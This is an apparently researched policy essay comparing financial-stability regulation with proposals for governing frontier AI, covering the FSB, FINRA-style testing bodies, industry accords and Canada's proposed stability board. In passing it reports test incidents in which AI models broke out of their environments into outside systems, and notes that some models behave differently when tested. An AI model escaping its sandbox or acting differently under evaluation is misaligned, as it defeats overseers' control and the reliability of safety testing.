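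The OpenAI case fits the engineering explanation less well, because its models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software. Still, OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The sceptic is right about the immediate cause of Anthropic's incidents, but lenders' carelessness also began as a management problem inside individual firms and became systemic because many made the same mistake at once.

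The effects of the incidents were far from systemic. No essential service stopped, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the models had pursued only narrow aims connected with their tests. The incidents do show that companies had limited control over models they had not released, and some companies discovered this only after the fact. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" and expected other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

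### Bailey's letter

Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August, and the FSB published the letter on 31 August. According to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*, the letter focused on AI, unlike his previous two, which covered subjects such as the Middle East conflict and private credit.

Bailey's most immediate concern was cyberattacks. He warned that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the markets, especially because many financial firms rely on the same few outside suppliers (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once. He also wrote that weak laws or slow recovery in one country could endanger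 others, since an AI incident can start anywhere.

An attacker could use an AI model to find a flaw in software that many banks share. If the attacker exploits it before the banks install a fix, several could lose access to their records on the same day. Customers who cannot see their balances may then try to withdraw money from banks that still work. Britain's National Risk Register includes a case of this kind, in which attackers overwrite a financial system's data and restoring it could take years, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The Record also noted that software companies had issued more fixes in 2026 but that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks exploiting the newly disclosed flaws.

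In May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do in cyber operations, and worked faster and at lower cost (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 30 June Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Portugal that fixes were only a partial answer, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs and hurried fixes can themselves cause failures (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world.

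Breeden also discussed how AI could cause a sell-off without an attack. If many trading firms use AI agents that respond to the same event in the same way, they may all sell at once. Banks selling similar assets have long posed this problem, but AI would leave less time for anyone to intervene. The safeguards she mentioned include circuit breakers that would stop trading across a market. She said that, for now, firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

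Bailey's request to governments went beyond finance. He said many countries lacked adequate protocols for developing, releasing and deploying advanced models, and he wanted safe release to be a global priority. A release protocol might have helped in June by settling in advance when a government could recall a model. It would have done less to prevent the break-ins, which happened during tests, in several cases with models the public could not use, so governments would also need rules for testing inside companies.

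The FSB said it was looking at steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise", which is a significant limit. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 15 October, recommends 12 practices for banks and other financial firms that use AI. Four cover how boards and managers oversee AI, and the rest cover managing its risks from first use to retirement. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" because AI agents do not reason like people. Bailey told the G20 in October that safe use of AI in finance would be prominent in the FSB's 2027 work, as ABC Color's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026) reports.

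### When many firms share one supplier

Bailey's worry about concentrated suppliers can be put into numbers. Suppose 100 firms each use a separate system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), for k from 10 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of 100. The answer is about 0.000000076, or 8 years in every 100 million. If all the firms share one system with the same 1% chance of failure, all of them fail together in one year out of 100. In both cases an average of one firm fails per year, so a supervisor who looked at each firm separately would see no difference.

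The difference matters if many failures together do more damage than the same number spread over time. When one payment company fails, its customers can switch to another, but they can't if all of them fail at once. The table's last column is based on the simple assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so 100 failures together do 10,000 times as much damage as one.

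| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail | Average yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | 1 | 8 in 100 million | Practically zero | 2 |
| Four suppliers with 25 firms each | 1 | About 4 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| One supplier | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| One supplier, ten times as reliable | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

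The last row contains the best argument for sharing. A large supplier may be much more reliable than anything a small firm could run, which would mean far fewer failures in total. The average damage is still five times as high as with separate systems, but it would be lower than theirs if the supplier were 100 times as reliable. A regulator therefore needs to know how reliable the supplier is, how many customers it has, and how badly they would cope without it.

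Using several suppliers helps only if they fail independently. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all fully or partly out of service for 93 minutes (Ticong 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*). Grok's owner blamed a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" that also rely on it. Anthropic attributed Claude's outage to infrastructure problems, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro reported that Anthropic rents computing capacity from Grok's owner, and that some people suspected Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. No company has confirmed a connection. If four suppliers depended on one data centre with a 1% chance of failure, the arrangement in the second row of the table would be no safer than the one in the third.

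AI can create systemic risk in the financial sense by making many firms depend on the same few models or by helping one attacker strike many firms that share software. The current size of the risk is harder to estimate because governments have little data on which essential services would stop if a particular model did.

### Financial tools and their counterparts

Finance has tools for preventing failures, supervising the riskiest firms and dealing with crises. The AI equivalents are weaker for supervision than for prevention, and weakest for crises.

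| Tool in finance | Nearest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Pre-release evaluation | No agreed pass mark |
| List of systemically important banks | EU class of models with "systemic risk" | Measures the model's abilities more than customers' dependence |
| Resident bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic | No legal powers |
| Capital buffer | Safety margin in a model's filters | Nobody knows how much harm it can absorb |
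| Resolution plan | Shutdown plans and older models as substitutes | Mostly proposals |
| Emergency lending | None | Nobody can create spare computing power on demand |

In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and estimates whether each bank would have enough capital left. Pre-release evaluation also tests how an AI model would behave in bad conditions, but it measures abilities and habits that have no natural minimum. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within bounds. Breeden added that some models behave differently when under test. Evaluations can also do harm themselves, since the AI break-ins happened during them, whereas a stress test on paper cannot bankrupt a bank.

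The EU's AI Act has the closest equivalent to the list of systemically important banks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models on grounds such as their abilities or number of business users. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

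Unlike a bank's score, this threshold reflects growth across the whole industry, because more models cross it if every developer doubles its computing power. But achieving a given ability takes less and less computing power, so later models could match today's abilities and still fall outside the presumption unless the Commission lowers the threshold. The Act also has exemptions for research and for testing before a model reaches the market, so whether it covers break-ins by unreleased models is open to dispute.

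In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work in the offices of large American banks all year. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that allow it to remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

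Embedded evaluators can see what outside testers cannot, such as how a company treats warnings from its staff. METR's separate agreement to investigate the Claude break-ins lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. But that agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must consent to extend it, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An examiner's agency can also order a bank to change its practices. METR's main power is to publish its findings, which works only if customers, investors or governments respond.

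Anthropic's filters have a loose counterpart to bank capital. The company deliberately makes them block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Like capital, the margin is a drawback in ordinary times but helps when things go wrong. However, a supervisor knows that a bank with capital of 5 can absorb a loss of 5, and nobody can say how much a filter's margin can absorb. Each developer also chooses its own margin while competing for users who dislike refusals.

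For crises, Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, proposed shutdown protocols for models, circuit breakers and a formal crisis role for the AI safety institutes. Shutting down a model is easier than winding up a bank, but bank resolution also keeps essential services running, which a shutdown alone does not. In June Anthropic's older models stayed available, which gave customers an imperfect substitute. Breeden raised the possibility of requiring key financial firms to have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements for one firm to take over another's basic functions. She compared these measures with deposit insurance and with the bonds that absorb losses at the largest banks. Her measures would protect the users of AI but place no requirements on its developers.

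Emergency lending works because a central bank can create as much money as a sound bank needs during a run. Computing power, by contrast, takes months or years to build, and no public authority keeps a large reserve of it. A government could pay for a reserve, or require suppliers to set aside capacity for hospitals and payment systems, but no such international arrangement exists.

### Where the analogy breaks down

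Banking supervisors can add up risks in euros or dollars, but AI risks have no common unit. As a result, in the June dispute the Commerce Department treated a jailbreak as a reason for a worldwide ban, while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

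A scale like this would help officials decide which jailbreak to address first, but it would not let them add ten small jailbreaks together or compare a jailbreak with an outage. Defenders of the analogy can reply that banking's risk weights are also conventions, and that regulators spent decades revising them. An AI stability board could begin with measurable quantities, such as how many hospitals use a given model and how long they could work without it. Even this would probably be slow, since the FSB failed to find a lasting method for insurers.

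Models also differ from banks because people can copy them, so no authority can take one over as it would a failing bank. According to Breeden, open-source models may trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, so restricting a closed model may gain regulators no more time than that. They could not count on containing the danger for good, but the delay is still useful if software companies and banks use it to repair flaws, as the restricted release of Mythos 5 was meant to let them do.

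A bank's mistakes first appear as losses in its own accounts, which its shareholders bear and supervisors can see. When an AI company makes a mistake, the harm may fall entirely on outsiders. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package were running the tests. Extra capital at an AI developer would do little for such victims unless the law made the developer compensate them. Strict liability or compulsory insurance could make the company bear some of the harm, though no insurer could cover a catastrophe on the scale of an epidemic. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, so the difference is one of degree.

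Most financial crises are not deliberate, whereas some people use AI deliberately to cause harm and change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Because attackers choose the weakest point, past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do, which also undermines the fixed 1% in the calculation above.

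Finance has some experience with adversaries. Banks deal with fraud and money laundering every day, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) exists because criminals move to countries with weak rules. But a supervisor can publish a recession scenario without making a recession more likely, whereas detailed results from testing a model's ability to help with cyberattacks would show attackers what it can help them do. An AI stability board would therefore have to keep some of its evidence secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the board was doing its job.

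## The industry-funded standards body proposed in July 2026

On 14 July 2026, a month after the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent body to test such models before release. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, set out the plan in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and modelled the body on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. It would begin as an American institution, so it would not itself be an AI stability board. But it could supply common tests and an agreed limit on what developers may release, both of which governments would need for such a board.

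### What Hassabis proposed

The United States would set up the body as a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and Hassabis wanted it to be substantial so that the body could hire leading experts and run large-scale tests. His essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members would hold a majority, including some winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and that industry and government would also have seats. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

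The body would first decide which models to test by choosing benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

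Participation would be voluntary at first. A lab would share its model with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests. Examiners would measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. If the model could act as an agent, they would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis also wanted them to check whether AI-generated images carry watermarks and whether people can read the model's reasoning.

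The labs would help write the first tests, which is a weakness because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them without making it safer. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to build enough skill to write its own tests and keep them from the labs. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy.

The second stage could begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Developers would then have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Until the second stage began, a lab could release a model even after a bad result. Hassabis did not specify what would count as a pass, or who would decide that the tests were ready. He also briefly suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the situation became serious enough. He did not say who would decide this or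 whether a lab could refuse.

Defining frontier models by ability avoids a weakness of the EU's threshold for computing power, because a dangerous model trained with little computing power would still do well on the benchmarks. The drawbacks are that somebody has to run the benchmarks on a model to find out whether it needs further testing, and that a developer who wanted to avoid review could train a model to do badly on them. Hassabis expected labs to want the frontier label for its prestige. That may be true of companies that sell to banks and governments, but it is less likely of a developer with something to hide.

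The plan would probably have made the June dispute more orderly. TechCentral, a South African technology site, pointed out that examiners would have tested Fable 5 against a known protocol before release, and that Anthropic could have fixed any flaws found later through an agreed process instead of receiving an order on a Friday night. But the Commerce Department would have kept its export-control powers and could still have acted outside the protocol.

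Some of Hassabis's competitors quickly supported the proposal. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his colleague Mustafa Suleyman among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, called it a good starting point for discussions. The main opponents were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models.

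### How FINRA works

In 1938, Congress let brokers form associations to police their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA took over the job in 2007, after the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and settles disputes.

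If FINRA's examiners find that a firm has misled its customers, its enforcement staff can file a complaint. A hearing panel can then fine the firm, suspend it or expel it, which ends its business with the public. The firm can appeal to a second FINRA panel, then to the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA, and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most new FINRA rules, usually after public comment.

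FINRA's enforcement record is mixed. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty up to then, for misleading millions of customers and for outages that locked them out during the market turmoil of March 2020. But FINRA, like the SEC, failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member for decades while he ran a Ponzi scheme in another part of the same firm. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that examiners had come across facts about Madoff that they should have pursued, and that FINRA had also missed warnings about another fraudster, Allen Stanford.

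FINRA had no authority over the advisory side of Madoff's business, where the fraud took place. An AI body that saw models only in the last 30 days before release would have a similar gap in its oversight. It would not have seen the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the misconduct records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. These figures show that many repeat offenders stay in business under FINRA, but they cannot settle whether it works, because nobody knows how much misconduct there would have been without it.

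### Can a private body hold public power?

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private organisations. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In 2025 it similarly accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission had the final say.

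Alpine Securities, a brokerage, sued FINRA under this principle after FINRA tried to expel it through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, at a preliminary stage, that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a firm out of business without prior government review. The court did not strike down FINRA as a whole, and it let the disciplinary case continue.

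This problem would hardly arise in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, because labs would take part by agreement. It would arise once companies had to pass the tests to sell their models. If the body alone could refuse a pass, a rejected developer would probably sue on the same ground as Alpine. If a federal agency had to confirm each refusal first, the decision would take longer, and the plan allows only 30 days. If the tests took 25 of those days, officials would have five days to review evidence that few people outside the labs can understand.

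### A federal agency or an international forum

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already proposed a way around this difficulty in June. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The government itself could block a model or reverse its release. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency, or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, would do the testing. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

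Amodei also wanted to limit the government's power. Officials could block a model only for the four listed dangers, and there would be safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's unpublished order against his company is a good example of what he wanted to prevent.

OpenAI published its own testing framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, compared the two and identified one sharp difference, which was that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. It added that most of what such a regime would need, including qualified assessors and definitions of thresholds, did not yet exist.

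OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focused more on the international side. He first suggested a US-led forum to G7 leaders at their summit in France, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would bring together governments and independent experts to set standards, analyse risks impartially and guard against unsafe racing between labs. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

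Altman's forum is the closest of the three plans to an AI stability board, because governments would sit in it together. It would also offer a reward for good behaviour, which the FSB has never had. But American companies control that reward, and since June it has been clear that the American government does too, because it can cut off foreign users. A country would have to trust both before it gave up much in return. Inspection would also be difficult, as SiliconANGLE notes, because outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre.

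Official policy at the time was much more modest than any of these plans. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over worries about competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

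| Plan | Who tests | Which models | Dangers covered | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Those above a secret cyber threshold | Cyberattacks | Nobody |
| Amodei, June | A federal agency, or private evaluators it authorises | Those above a level of computing power | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | The government, from the start |
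| Altman, 1 July | Experts in an international forum | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; rule-breakers could lose access |
| Hassabis, 14 July | An industry-funded body with federal agencies | Those above benchmark scores | Cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and others | Nobody at first; later a pass would be a condition of US sale |

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop a release anyway. The practical choice was therefore between an agreed procedure for stopping model releases and an improvised one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately conceded this after intervening twice in one summer, first with Anthropic and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

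### From a federal body to a private one

In July, three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body like FINRA and that the White House was reviewing it. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, which summarizes reporting by The Information for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, officials had drafted an executive order but dropped the idea after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it in public. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

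On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers were still undefined.

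李 adds that SAFA would also work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test frontier models. The group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluator METR, but had not yet approached all of the candidates.

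Without a government supervisor, SAFA would lack what makes FINRA's decisions enforceable. No law would require a developer to join, no agency could correct a weak rule, and an expelled member could keep selling. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in TechCentral that the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee succeeded because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. He called a voluntary rule a suggestion, not a standard. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had made the same point about the companies' offer in June, and recommended that governments accept it on condition that they and civil society join in.

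On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a second arrangement, a voluntary accord, at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the audit findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. According to the accord's text, the steps might later become law.

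Zuckerberg had opposed a common body, but he could sign the accord because it leaves the controls and the auditors to each company. He thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord has more signatories than SAFA has founders partly because it commits them to less. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, argues that all the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and complains that the accord has no deadlines.

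The deadlines came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to do the following:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
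- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Stan (2026) also covered the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But auditors need standards to audit against, and the companies will write their own minimum standards a month after the auditors start. SAFA could supply common standards and decide who is qualified to audit, but only if its founders keep to their timetable and the other signatories accept the result.

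Binding rules have come from the states. According to Tam's legal overview from late November, *United States*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and tests before deployment, but none has passed. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI has welcomed these laws as steps towards a national standard and then a US-led global framework (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

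Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He has said he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. An industry-funded body risks this in two ways. The labs might weaken the tests, or make them so expensive that smaller rivals cannot afford them. These dangers are opposites, but a large company could gain from both if the rules were easy for it to pass and costly for others.

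If a review cost a developer $10 million in staff time and computing power, that would be 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. Hassabis replies that models below the frontier would be exempt. This would protect most start-ups, but not a small company that builds a model good enough to compete.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* gives the most detailed advice on capture. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published it on 23 July. It is by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi, who advised the US standards institute on AI, and Kat Duffy. They compare labs that fund their own evaluators to banks before 2008, which paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than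 industry members on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over the years and the board can come to favour the industry without any change in the number of seats each side holds.

Nguyen and colleagues would split the body's work into three separately funded parts. People not funded by AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. Research institutions and non-profit groups with a record of public service would run the tests, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit their money and access to their models together for several years, including models they use only internally, so that no lab can quietly withdraw either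 after a bad result.

The separation guards well against lenient standards, since a lab could not threaten the budget of the people who write them. The commitment on access would cover the unreleased models behind several of the break-ins, unlike Hassabis's 30-day review. Neither measure lowers the cost for a small developer, although free use of shared equipment would help. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify who would provide the neutral money, and the obvious source was gone after the White House dropped its plan.

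Companies can also gain influence through careers, not only funding, because most people who can test a frontier model work for a company that builds one or may want to later. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a separate profession, but this will take years. Until then, evaluators will often have to ask the lab that built the model what a result means.

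Amodei's agency could have this problem too, even though it would be public. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the FAA had left much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. But a federal agency has to answer to Congress, which investigated those crashes, while SAFA, as the companies planned it in September, would answer to its members.

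### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, has likened the large labs' plans to a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat against rivals, according to AI Central. Gomez does not object to outside testing as such. Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and so agreed to some independent testing and common technical standards (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

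The charge fits the proposed slowdown best. If three labs all delay their next models by six months, none of them loses customers to the other two. Each saves on computing power and can keep charging for the models it already has. The public may gain time to repair software or improve safeguards, but the agreement would be just as profitable if the danger were imaginary, so an outsider cannot tell from the agreement itself whether safety is the reason for it.

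Under US competition law, good intentions do little to justify an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because the law is based on the premise that competition is good, and exceptions are for Congress to make. Courts would reject the same defence from labs that agreed among themselves to slow down.

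Common tests carry less legal risk. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually accept this when the process is fair. But the process can be abused, as in a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire-safety code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Court held that they were not immune from a competition suit. An AI standards body in which closed labs had most of the votes could shut out open-source developers in much the same way, by treating published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as unsafe in themselves.

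Nguyen and colleagues recommend independent control over the standards, which is a good protection against this kind of exclusion, but their design would not make a joint slowdown lawful. In finance, the Supreme Court has shielded some agreements among stock exchange members from competition law because the SEC supervised them closely. Hassabis's version, with federal supervision, might have received similar protection. The version without it almost certainly would not, so its members would have to ask Congress for an exemption, persuade the government to order the slowdown, or each slow down alone.

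### Models and governments outside its reach

Hassabis wants the same rules for every frontier model, including Chinese and open ones. A condition of sale would give the United States some leverage over Chinese companies that offer their models to American customers, and over American cloud companies that host them, but none over a model file that anyone can download. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes the technology safer, and has released his latest model as open source. Hassabis predicted in his interview that within 18 months open-source models might have today's cyber abilities and worse, beyond any government's control.

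SAFA would have an even narrower reach. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in its first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if their models cross a threshold.

One reply is that the limit applies equally to Amodei's agency and any other national regulator, so it does not count against an industry body in particular. Another is that testing the leading closed models is worth doing even if nobody can test the rest. When a test reveals a new ability in a closed model, everyone else has a few months to prepare before open models catch up. That warning helps only if the body passes its findings to the software companies and foreign governments that would have to act on them.

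Secrecy makes that difficult. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a body with early access to every frontier model would produce it constantly and become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If intelligence agencies classified everything, the body would become an arm of the state. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearance would use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

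Other countries could also use the public ratings if they trusted them. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies, and recommend that the body reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. Reserving seats would cost little, need no treaty, and bring the body a step closer to an AI stability board. It would still leave out most of the countries that buy frontier AI but do not build it. TechCentral noted that no African government would have a say in which models reach its own market.

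## Canada's global technology stability board, June to December 2026

While American AI companies worked on a private standards body, Canada's government began to promote a public one. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants countries to set up a technology stability board like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he used to chair. WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* reports that he took the post in November 2011 and later began a second term. He held it until 2018, so he was chair when the FSB wrote its standard on loss-absorbing bonds.

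Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have described the board in interviews, press conferences and talks with other governments. By 3 December 2026 they had named some of its tasks but not its members, powers or budget.

### A warning about dependence

Carney compared AI with banking before he proposed a board. On 14 June, two days after the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he told reporters in Ireland that this was what could happen when countries relied too much on certain models. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). According to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, he compared the situation to the links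 between banks in 2008 and spoke of "model risk".

In banking, model risk usually means the danger of losing money because a mathematical model is wrong. Carney used the term for many countries' dependence on the same few AI models. The two meanings overlap when hospitals or banks all use one AI model and it makes the same mistake in all of them or stops working for all of them at once.

In June he proposed having more suppliers as the remedy. Ten days earlier his government had launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy that included a supercomputer and other computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The strategy also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. If all those businesses used the same American model, shutting it down in 2034 could affect five times as many Canadian firms as shutting it down in 2026.

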